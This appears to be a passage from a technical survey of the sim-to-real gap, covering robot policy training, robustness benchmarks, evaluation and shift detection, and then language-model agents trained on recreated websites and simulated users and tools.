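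Practising on hardware is harder for a walking robot because it can fall. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) describes LIFT, which learns a model of the robot's dynamics in simulation, updates it with real data, and trains the policy mostly inside the model. The team started with a policy for the Booster T1 humanoid that worked in two simulators but failed on the real robot. Several minutes of real data improved it substantially. The process still took hours because the robot collected 8 seconds of data or less at a time, then stopped while the model and policy were updated, and its batteries needed frequent changes. An experiment can therefore take far longer than the minutes of data it uses would suggest.

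In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a robotic arm to support a humanoid while it practises, detect its failures and reset it, so training needs little human help. To fine-tune a walking policy to follow speed commands, they adjusted only one latent variable, which represents the robot's dynamics. This limits how far the policy can drift from what it learned in simulation, so the simulated training must already include a suitable way of walking.

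### Choosing by budget

At 20 seconds per run, ten runs take about three minutes, a hundred about half an hour, and ten thousand about 56 hours, not counting resets and repairs.

| Real runs | Reasonable choices | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | Fit one or two simulator settings, using runs chosen to reveal them | Some setting is close to reality, and the engineer knows which settings are in doubt |
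| About 100 | Learn a correction to the simulator | The runs cover the states that the new policy will visit |
| About 100 | Fine-tune with guidance from simulated values | The simulator ranks states correctly, and the robot can fail safely |
| About 10,000 | Train mainly on real data, starting with exploratory policies from the simulator | The machine survives the exploration, and the environment stays the same |

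*Ways to spend a real-data budget. The boundaries are rough and depend on the length and difficulty of the task.*

It rarely makes sense to train a neural network on only ten real runs. If the engineer doesn't know which simulator setting is wrong, it is better to keep a robust or randomized policy and watch how it fails. A video of a foot catching on the floor may be more informative than a fitted friction coefficient.

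With a hundred real runs, the choice of method depends on whether the engineer can run new policies on the robot. If so, fine-tuning has the best evidence from real hardware. If the only data are an existing log, the engineer can fit the simulator, learn a correction or use an off-dynamics method. DARC-style penalties are suitable only if the simulator already includes the real failures that matter. If the policy trained in simulation never comes close to succeeding on the robot, the engineer should use some of the runs for exploratory policies, as in the puck experiment.

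With ten thousand real runs, simulated data may do more harm than good late in training, although policies and values learned in simulation remain useful as a starting point. But ten thousand runs have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, so the engineer still needs a simulator or an uncertainty set that includes that failure.

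## Testing a policy before it is deployed

Real runs are too slow and too few to try a policy under every condition it may meet, so engineers do most of their testing in simulation. The training score is a poor substitute for a separate test. It covers only the environments used in training. A reasonable test has seven steps:

1. Freeze the policy, so that it stops learning.
2. Measure its return in the nominal environment.
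3. Change one thing at a time, such as friction, sensor noise or delay, and increase the change until the policy fails.
4. Change several things together.
5. Include changes that played no part in training, and some that begin partway through a run.
6. Report the nominal, average and worst scores, and count falls and other damage separately from the return.
7. Repeat the test with policies trained from different random starts.

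A policy trained on friction coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0 also needs testing outside that range, for example at 0.4, because a good score at 0.8 shows only that training worked. Changes during a run need their own tests because they occur after the policy has started a movement. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose robot policies, pairs changes made before a run, such as moving an object, with the same changes made during it.

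The lowest of many noisy scores is usually too low, so the engineer should rerun the policy in the lowest-scoring environments before drawing conclusions. For example, suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in each of 27 environments, and the engineer runs it 20 times in each. There is a 70% chance that at least one environment will show a success rate of 75% or less.

An engineer about to deploy one policy mainly needs more test runs, which give a more accurate score for that policy. Someone choosing between methods needs to train several policies with each method, because only repeated training shows how much a method's results vary.

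### How a grid can miss the worst case

With two or three uncertain parameters, the obvious way to look for the worst case is to test the policy on an evenly spaced grid of values. Zouitine and colleagues do this in their benchmark suite, RRLS, which varies up to three masses or friction coefficients per robot.

A grid of test conditions is reliable only if performance changes smoothly between neighbouring points. Suppose a walking robot carries a load on a springy mount. Between 2.2 and 2.6 kg, the load bounces in time with the robot's steps and topples it. The robot would pass tests at 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg, so the grid would miss this failure.

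Such a gap is harder to find with more parameters. Suppose the failures lie in a randomly placed region that spans a tenth of each parameter's range. A grid with five values per parameter hits the region with probability 1/3 for one parameter, 1/9 for two and 1/27 for three, even though the three-parameter grid contains 125 environments. Using ten values per parameter raises the probability for three parameters to 70%, but requires 1,000 environments.

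A grid also holds everything else fixed, so it misses failures that depend on a fourth parameter or on friction that changes during a run. The chosen range can also leave out important cases. For Hopper, the RRLS range for torso mass stops at 3.0, below the nominal mass of 3.53, so the grid excludes the unmodified robot.

A grid is best used as a first pass. The engineer can then run an optimizer from the lowest-scoring points, or train new adversaries against the frozen policy. Even then, the policy's true worst-case score may be lower than the lowest score found.

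### Two earlier benchmark suites

Zouitine and colleagues used RRLS to compare five methods on five simulated robots, training each method from ten random starts. They scaled the scores so that ordinary training with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, gets 0, and M2TD3, which trains against the worst physical parameters, gets 1.

| Method | Worst score on the grid | Average score on the grid |
|---|---|---|
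| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Blended-action adversary | −0.58 | −0.58 |

*RRLS results with three varied parameters, averaged over the five robots.*

M2TD3 did best in the worst case and domain randomization did best on average, which are the objectives they were designed for. RARL beat ordinary training in the worst case but did worse on average, so reporting only one of these scores would be misleading. Results also varied widely between training runs. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.0 with a spread of ±3.3, which is too wide to establish that it beats ordinary training on that task.

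*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of change. It has over 60 tasks and can disturb the policy's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random noise, an adversary's choice, or a change to the robot's body or surroundings. It can occur throughout training and testing, or only in testing.

In tests on Half Cheetah, standard algorithms lost performance quickly as noise in observations or actions increased, especially if they had trained without noise. OMPO, a robust method designed for changing dynamics, also did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed fixed. In another test, a large language model received the task, the current state and the reward, and chose false observations to mislead a walking robot. These lowered the robot's return more than random noise from the same range. Each experiment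 compared only a few methods on a few tasks, so they don't show which robust methods work best in general.

### RobustRLlib

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a much broader comparison. Its library contains 23 algorithms: six standard ones, 15 robust ones, and two that are robust and also limit a measure of harm. It includes several methods described in earlier sections, such as RARL, domain randomization, RFQI, RAMBO and SPiDR.

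They tested these algorithms on 273 perturbation configurations, each a single change or a combination of changes. Of these, 220 vary one property at a time across walking, object handling, navigation and driving tasks. Another 44 compare different kinds of shift on Hopper, and the last nine cover combined shifts and the individual shifts that make them up. They trained each method from five random starts, froze each resulting policy and ran it 20 times per configuration. They scaled the scores so that 0 roughly matches a random policy and 100 an expert or other strong reference.

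The 220 configurations fall into four levels of severity. With walking robots, for example, gravity differs from its nominal value by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Both the robust and the standard methods scored lower as severity increased. The robust methods scored higher on average at every level, but their lead fell from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe.

The robust techniques add less than the lead suggests, because the two groups use different base algorithms. When Chen and colleagues compared methods with their own base algorithms, the two groups of online methods gained 5.5 and 6.6 points, while the three groups of offline methods gained 3.8, 2.5 and −0.1. The 95% intervals for the last two included zero. Offline methods that learn a generative model of the dynamics scored 9.8 points above the standard group but only 2.5 above their own base algorithm. Offline methods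 may gain little because a fixed dataset contains few examples of the changed conditions.

The mildest tests also favoured domain randomization. For the walking robots, domain randomization varied gravity, body proportions and motor strength by up to 10% from their nominal values during training, and the mildest tests changed the same three properties by exactly 10%. Only the more severe tests went outside the training range.

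The kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed best. Among online methods, a version of ATLA designed to withstand disturbed observations did best on those, but also on disturbed actions. Domain randomization did best on both changed dynamics and delays. Among offline methods, the best performer varied with the kind of shift. A method's intended target is a reasonable first guess, but an engineer still has to test each method on the shifts that matter.

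Combined shifts lowered scores more than any single shift. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method, the same version of ATLA, and the strongest offline method, RORL, which smooths the policy around recorded states. On Hopper, they combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy torques and delayed actions. On a task where an arm pushes an object, they combined changed dynamics with sensor noise, irregular control timing and a displaced goal. Both methods fell below half their nominal scores. Changed dynamics did the most damage in both tasks. On Hopper, delaying actions by only 8 to 16 milliseconds did the second most damage and lowered the score by about two-thirds by itself.

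### What a single score can hide

Chen and colleagues also had a simulated arm open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the training ranges, using three training runs per method and 128 test runs per condition. Policies trained with domain randomization and with SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6% of runs. They also measured how hard each policy pressed against the limits of the arm's joints and set a budget for the total per run. The SPiDR policy stayed within the budget in 84% of runs, and the domain randomization policy in none. This difference is unsurprising, because only SPiDR had the budget as a constraint during training. But the success rate alone would not have revealed it, and on real hardware the domain randomization policy might soon damage the arm.

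For a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, changes in the image can matter more than changes in physics. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one to insert a battery into a computer mouse using two robot arms. Under the largest changes tested, it kept 95% of its nominal performance when gravity was altered but only 33% when the images were blurred. Changing the brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but barely reduced performance, so the size of a change in the input is a poor measure of how harmful it is.

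These figures measure how closely the simulated arms followed a recorded demonstration. A policy that inserted the battery by a different route would score badly, and one that followed the route closely but missed the slot by a millimetre could score well.

The shifts in all three suites are mostly simulated, so the scores miss any effect the simulator leaves out. The severity levels also don't reflect how likely each shift is. An average over all of them gives a 40% change in gravity the same weight as a 10% loss of motor strength, which a draining battery could cause. Changed gravity can still stand in for an unmodelled load. In the pushing task, the combined test multiplied the masses of the arm's links by factors from 0.03 to 32, far beyond any plausible measurement error. Engineers can reuse the test code but should choose ranges that suit their own machine. If a policy fails under a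 plausible simulated shift, that is a good reason to delay deployment, but passing is weaker evidence that it will work.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real runs

To predict how often a policy will succeed in reality, an engineer can run many simulations and use a few real runs to correct their bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. Each real run i has a score Y_i, and a simulation of the same situation has a score f_i. A simple form of the estimate, with n such pairs and N further simulations, is

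(1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i).

The first term is the average score in the further simulations, and the second is the simulator's average error. Suppose a robot tries to cross 20 different icy ramps and succeeds on 14, but succeeds on 19 in simulations of the same ramps. The simulator then overestimates the success rate by 0.25. If the robot's success rate on 2,000 further simulated ramps is 0.93, the corrected estimate is 0.93 − 0.25 = 0.68.

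More simulation makes only the first term more precise. The variance of the second is Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for an average of the real runs alone. Simulation therefore helps only if the correlation between real and simulated scores exceeds

σ_f / (2σ_Y),

where σ_f and σ_Y are their standard deviations. If the two are equal, the correlation must exceed one half. On the icy ramps, suppose the one simulated failure was on a ramp where the real robot also failed. The corrected estimate is then about as precise as 22 real crossings would be without simulation, instead of 20. A simulator that almost never fails gives little information about which real runs will fail.

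Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm with two pick-and-place policies learned from demonstrations, using 60 paired evaluations at a time. For the first policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and SureSim saved over 25% of the real trials needed for an equally narrow confidence interval. For the second, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. Even with a useful correlation, the intervals stopped shrinking after a few hundred to a few thousand extra simulations. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of estimator to fine manipulation.

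The confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, but the test situations must be a random sample of those expected in deployment. Testing on easy ramps chosen for convenience would give a precise estimate of performance on those ramps, but it could overstate performance in deployment. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from public collections rather than from the same source as the real ones. The method also estimates average performance, so it gives no guarantee for the worst ramp.

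Katdare, Liu and Driggs-Campbell (2022) use recorded trajectories from the simulator and the real system to estimate how their dynamics differ. They then adjust the simulated reward so that its total better predicts the real return. They tested the method, which can use data recorded earlier, on a real arm with seven joints. But its error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples, compared with four times as many when simply averaging real runs.

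### Whether simulation picks the right policy

Often the engineer only needs to know which of several policies is best. Simulated scores can all be too high and still put the policies in the right order. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. *SimFoundry* (2026) also uses a measure that weights ranking errors by the difference in real scores. For each policy, it considers every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real score. It then averages these differences over all policies.

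Simulators differ in how well they predict the ranking of policies on real robots. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The average Spearman correlation with the real rankings was 0.40 for the simulator SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. With five policies, a random ordering reaches 0.7 about 12% of the time, so a single ranking is weak evidence that a simulator is predictive.

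REALM was also the only one of the three to reproduce which changes harmed the policies most. In reality, unfamiliar objects did the most damage, followed by new layouts. In VLA-Arena, new layouts did the most damage. Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised its correlation to 0.875, but too much fine-tuning can make the policies memorise fixed movements and hide how well they generalise.

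Simulators built from real scenes or real video often do better. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports strong agreement across six paired real and simulated environments. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned video model as the simulator and reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with a real leaderboard of eight policies. Agreement improved as the tests covered more varied scenes and tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) uses another video model and reports a correlation of 0.86 across kinds of unfamiliar conditions for its strongest policy. That model underestimated how often the policies succeeded, so it was more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting a success rate.

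These correlations are easier to achieve when the policies differ widely in quality. Choosing between two good candidates is harder. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies also scored higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, a difference small enough to be chance, but the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%.

SureSim can save many trials only if the simulator predicts which individual runs of one policy will succeed. This is much harder than predicting which policy is better overall, so SureSim may still save few trials when simulated and real results are highly correlated across policies.

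Many of the policies in these studies learned from demonstrations, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may exploit errors in the simulator it was trained in. It is therefore safer to also test such a policy in a different simulator, and to check the simulated ranking of policies against a few real runs before relying on that ranking.

### Detecting a changed environment

After deployment, the floor may become wetter or a motor may wear out. A monitor should detect when conditions have moved outside those the policy was trained for. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish two cases. A robot may reach a state it rarely saw in training, such as the top of a staircase, or the floor of a familiar corridor may now respond differently. The robot can try to avoid unfamiliar states, but a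 change in how the floor responds can make its usual actions unsafe everywhere, so the researchers aim to halt the system in that case.

Their detector learns to reconstruct transitions from the training environment and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is unusually large. They set the threshold from the errors on a separate set of normal transitions. This limits false alarms while conditions stay the same, but the share of real changes the detector catches depends on how much those changes raise the error.

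Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem if the monitor checks every step. If 1% of normal transitions exceed the threshold, a robot making 50 decisions a second has a false alarm every two seconds. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids this by adding up evidence over time:

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k).

Here e_t is the current prediction error, ν is its normal average and k is a margin that keeps small fluctuations from accumulating. With ν = 1, k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 5, a rise in the average error to 2 makes the sum grow by about 0.5 per step and triggers an alarm after about 10 steps. A rise to 1.4 is within the margin and may go unnoticed.

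*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors, including CUSUM, on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors reliably found disturbed observations and sudden switches between operating conditions. Delayed observations and changes in how the lander responded to actions were hard to detect, which is discouraging for sim-to-real transfer. The test covered only one policy in one simple environment, so detectors may do better elsewhere.

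Simple detectors can outperform more elaborate ones. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. On standard tests, it was on average about five percentage points more accurate than strong competitors and used about 1/600 of the computation.

Rare failures are slow to detect with any method. The warehouse robot's cautious policy drives fast for 11 steps per run. If the slip rate rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of dropped boxes in ten runs rises from about one to about three. But three or more drops would also occur in 8% of ten-run periods if the slip rate stayed at 1%. The monitor would need more runs or an earlier sign of trouble, such as falling grip force.

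The engineer should calibrate the monitor on the whole range of environments that the policy can handle. If the policy trained on friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0, a monitor calibrated only at 0.8 may raise a false alarm at 0.5. The calibration data should also include some successful real runs, or the monitor may treat every harmless difference between simulation and reality as a fault.

A monitor can also check the policy's behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which looks for two signs of failure. Successive planned actions may be inconsistent, or the robot may behave steadily but make no progress, as when an arm stalls in place. Sentinel can detect a failure without identifying what changed in the environment.

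### What to fall back on

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do. In *Back on Track* (2026), a second policy takes over briefly to make a correction, then returns control to the original one. This suits a temporary problem, such as a badly placed gripper. If the floor has become permanently slippery, the original policy will probably fail again, so a slower controller should keep control until someone has retrained or retested the policy.

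*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a fallback for an electricity network in which a conventional optimizer takes control when the policy's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The method finds held-out states where the policy does much worse than a reference policy, then sets the threshold so that uncertainty exceeds it in all but a small fraction of them. With 100 such states and an allowed miss rate of 5%, the threshold would be close to the fifth-lowest uncertainty among them. This ties the fallback to likely harm and not only to novelty, but the miss rate may not hold if the network changes in a way that the held-out data do not represent.

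Simple responses do not always help. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested pausing the robot, replaying actions from an undisturbed run, and returning the robot to its earlier pose. The effect of pausing depended on the policy. If an object has moved, a robot replaying old actions will reach for where the object used to be.

The fallback must also work from the state in which the alarm occurs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its theory that a safe fallback action is always available, and warns that collision rates in simulation cannot replace validation in the real system. The warehouse robot always has a safe fallback because it can drive slowly, but a humanoid halfway down a staircase may fall if it stops. The engineer should therefore start some test runs in states where the monitor is likely to hand over control,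 and check that the fallback can recover from them.

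## Language-model agents trained in simulated environments

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a button, searching a database or replying to a customer. Developers now train many of these agents by reinforcement learning on copies of websites, with mock software tools and in conversations with simulated users. The agents then use real websites and deal with real people, so they face the same kind of mismatch between training and deployment as a robot trained in a simulator.

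Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort these mismatches by the part of the MDP they affect. Typos and requests in another language change the observations, tools with similar names change the available actions, and tools that time out or return incomplete data change the transitions. Real use also has costs and delays that the training reward may leave out. In tests the paper cites, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when instructions were in Chinese instead of English, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in Chinese values where the software expected English ones.

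An agent trained with tools that never fail is unprepared for failures. Suppose a booking takes 20 tool calls, each with an independent 5% chance of failing in deployment. An agent that gives up at the first failure completes 36% of bookings, while one that retries each failed call once completes 95%. Both complete every booking in training, so training does not reward learning to retry.

### Copying a website

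Some developers train agents on live websites, as *OpenWebRL* (2026) does. But purchases made during training are real, the sites are hard to reset, and many block automated visitors. *WebHarbor* (2026) tested two benchmarks that use live websites and found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one, and changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in the other outdated.

Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, automate the copying:

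1. A coding agent receives screenshots of a website and writes a working imitation with its own database.
2. It tries out the imitation in a browser and repairs the faults it finds.
3. A language model writes tasks, each with a short program that checks the result.
4. The agent in training attempts the tasks, and the checking programs decide which attempts succeeded.

Making a copy takes about 84 minutes and costs $3.60 on average, but 39 of 136 attempts failed. When people inspected a sample of the finished copies, logging in worked 95% of the time and searching 81%. The checking programs were right for only 76% of tasks.

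The most common cause of faulty checks here was that resetting a database changed its contents, which probably made the stored answer out of date. An outdated answer makes the check reject correct attempts, which wastes training data. Accepting wrong attempts is worse, because the agent learns to repeat them.

*WebHarbor* adds human reviewers to catch faults in copied websites. In a pilot study of 26 copied sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. The project took 57 contributors about five months and produced 153 sites. The sites also include plausible wrong choices, so an agent can't succeed by picking the only product on the page.

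Even a perfect copy of a website goes out of date when the real site changes. *TimeWarp* (2026) therefore builds several versions of the same websites and tests whether agents can handle the differences between them.

### From copied websites to live ones

Training on copied websites improves performance on live ones. Chae and colleagues let two small models attempt tasks on 97 copied websites, kept the successful attempts and trained the models to imitate them. They then tested the models on 220 tasks on live websites not used in training. Qwen3-4B completed 45 tasks, up from 29 before training, and a Llama model completed 54, up from 25. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), reinforcement learning on generated websites raised an agent's success rate on a similar live test from 23.0% to 28.7%. Its success rate on desktop computer tasks also rose, from 24.5% to 31.4%, although it had trained only on websites.

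These gains show that skills transfer, but they don't measure the sim-to-real gap. In *ScaleWoB*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared results in their synthetic phone apps with results on a sample of tasks in real apps, and report that assessments made in the synthetic apps carry over to the real ones. Five agents completed 28% of the synthetic tasks on average, compared with 92% for people.

### Simulated users are too easy

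Customer-service agents usually practise on customers played by another language model. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this approach on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks. They kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same and compared 31 simulated users with 451 people playing the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

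Simulated users tend to be polite, patient and forthcoming. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. A real customer may just ask for help with a return, while a simulated one often gives a full name, email address and order number at once, so the agent gets little practice at asking for missing details. But the agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, apparently because those models had trouble following the instructions for playing the customer.

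The grader was also unreliable. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. The human customers judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partly successful. Some of these disagreements may be the customers' mistakes, since they can't see the database. But an agent trained on this reward would often learn from a score that its customer disagrees with.

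Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated runs can both underestimate and overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They chose 18 retail tasks of varying difficulty and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs. It succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs. Chance explains part of the first difference, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes completes. The second difference is also uncertain, because there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty.

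Simulated users also represented some groups less accurately than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

### Training with more realistic users

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations, including people's own reports of why they wrote each message. The simulator was also trained to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements partway through or not answering a clarifying question. One agent was then trained with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. Both were tested in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent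 trained with the new simulator scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for the other, and did better with all nine users. The test users were language models, so the result doesn't establish that the agent would do better with people.

The few tests of trained agents with human users are encouraging. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), 76 people worked with an assistant trained to ask useful questions. Their results came closer to the reference texts and images than with the untrained assistant, even though they answered fewer questions (an average of 2.8 instead of 4.9). *UserRL* (2025) reports that its agents tended to do better with real users than with simulated ones, perhaps because people treated the agent as a collaborator. But the study had only five participants, all computer science PhD students.

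### Environments that a language model makes up

A language model can also simulate the software an agent uses, writing what a terminal, search engine or database would return for each command. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) uses a model to simulate the tools and the user, and to grade the results. This approach needs no working copy of the software, but if the same model simulates the environment and grades the results, there is no outside check to correct its mistakes.

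*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to simulate environments, using more than 10 million recorded interactions, then trained agents inside it and tested them with real tools. Plain simulation helped little, with the success rate falling from 32.4% to 31.5% on one benchmark and rising from 21.5% to 24.6% on another. When the simulator also received instructions to inject errors, withhold intermediate results and split answers over several pages, the rates rose to 36.1% and 33.8%. These faults may not explain all of the improvement, because the instructions came with a summary of the hidden database and the final state that the task required, which would also have made the simulated answers more consistent.

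For web search, the team invented worlds, such as a smartphone market in 2029 with products that do not exist, so that the agent had to search instead of answering from memory. The simulated search results included hints but not full answers. On a real search benchmark, an agent trained this way scored 50.3, compared with 34.0 before training and 45.6 for an agent trained with a live search engine over the same number of steps.

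Training in simulation gave the better result, despite being less realistic, because the agent had to learn to open more pages, 4.0 per task instead of 2.5. The agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5 because real search snippets often contained enough information. Opening more pages helps on this benchmark because its tasks require large tables of facts, but it might only waste time on everyday questions.

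### Randomizing the tools

Domain randomization is easy to apply to software, because a few lines of code can rename a tool or make it fail. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 22 kinds of disturbance from bug reports and published studies, and tested 21 models on 199 short tasks.

| Disturbance | Typical loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Typos and rewordings | under 5 |
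| Duplicate or similar tools | 10 to 20 |
| First tool call fails | about 30 |
| Misleading names, costs or response times | about 40 |

*Average losses in AgentRobustBench. A few large models lost nothing when given extra tools.*

Larger models were not reliably more robust. When the first tool call failed, Qwen3-32B lost 38 points and the much smaller Qwen3-8B lost 29.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues repeated an existing training recipe for a small model, but replaced the clean examples with disturbed ones. The loss from misleading tool descriptions fell from 45.0 to 33.1 points, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same, at 64.3% compared with 63.8%. The loss from failed calls also fell, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although no calls failed during training.

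The model was more persistent when trained with the disturbed examples. It gave up after a failed call in about 240 test cases, compared with 380 under the original training. But in this test, trying again with a correct call always earns full credit. A real agent must also learn when to stop, for example when it lacks permission or when a payment that seemed to fail has already gone through.

### Robust objectives for text

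The uncertainty sets from earlier sections are much harder to apply to text. Suppose the simulated shop always replies "Your order is cancelled" and the real one always replies "We have cancelled your order". The TV distance between the two reply distributions is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, although the agent should treat both replies the same way. Wasserstein distance requires a measure of how far apart two texts are, and counting changed words is a poor one because adding "not" can reverse a reply's meaning. Another language model could compare meanings, but the engineer would still have little basis for choosing a radius.

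These environments also have no equivalent of friction or mass to measure. Engineers can count how often a tool times out or how many messages are short, and use these rates to set the ranges for randomization. But matching a few rates doesn't make a simulated user realistic. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulated user's instructions to reflect their findings about people, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

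A robust objective that does work with text divides the training tasks into groups and maximizes the result on the worst one:

max over π of min over g of R_g(π),

where R_g is the average reward on group g. It needs only average rewards, not distances between texts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to reasoning problems, with groups based, for example, on how hard the model currently finds them. This guards against a change in the mix of tasks, but not against a tool or user that behaves in a new way. An engineer could make each simulated user a group, which would guard against the differences between them, though not against habits that all of them lack.

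Testing on a small amount of real data also applies well to language-model agents. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people to see whether the agents' ranking holds.

### Does the gap explain uneven progress?

Timothy B. Lee argues that sim-to-real gaps help explain why AI has advanced faster in programming and mathematics than in other professions. A programming language has exact rules, so code that works in training will generally work in use. In mathematics, computers can check proofs written in a language called Lean. Most other office work involves people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that AI will cause the massive disruption that many people expect in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

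The opposing view is that imperfect simulations are good enough, at least early in training, when even a rough simulation can reveal an agent's mistakes. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between simulation and reality is much smaller for websites than in robotics if the simulation reproduces how the site works. The results from *Qwen-AgentWorld* fit this view. Training in invented worlds removed a quarter of the search agent's shortfall from a perfect score, but only an eighth for a much larger model, whose score rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

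The measurements support a moderate version of Lee's argument. Simulated customers differ from real ones, and agents score up to 14 points higher with them. But training in simulation can still help, since agents trained in crude copies of websites improved on live ones. None of these studies compares progress between professions, so they can't show how much of the difference in progress the sim-to-real gap explains.

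Grading may matter as much as simulation. A proof checker gives the same verdict in training and in use, while τ-bench's reward often didn't match the customer's judgement. Programming also has a gap between simulation and deployment when a user has to explain what the program should do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks and found large differences in behaviour. Lee's argument therefore fits writing code to a precise specification better than working out what a client wants.
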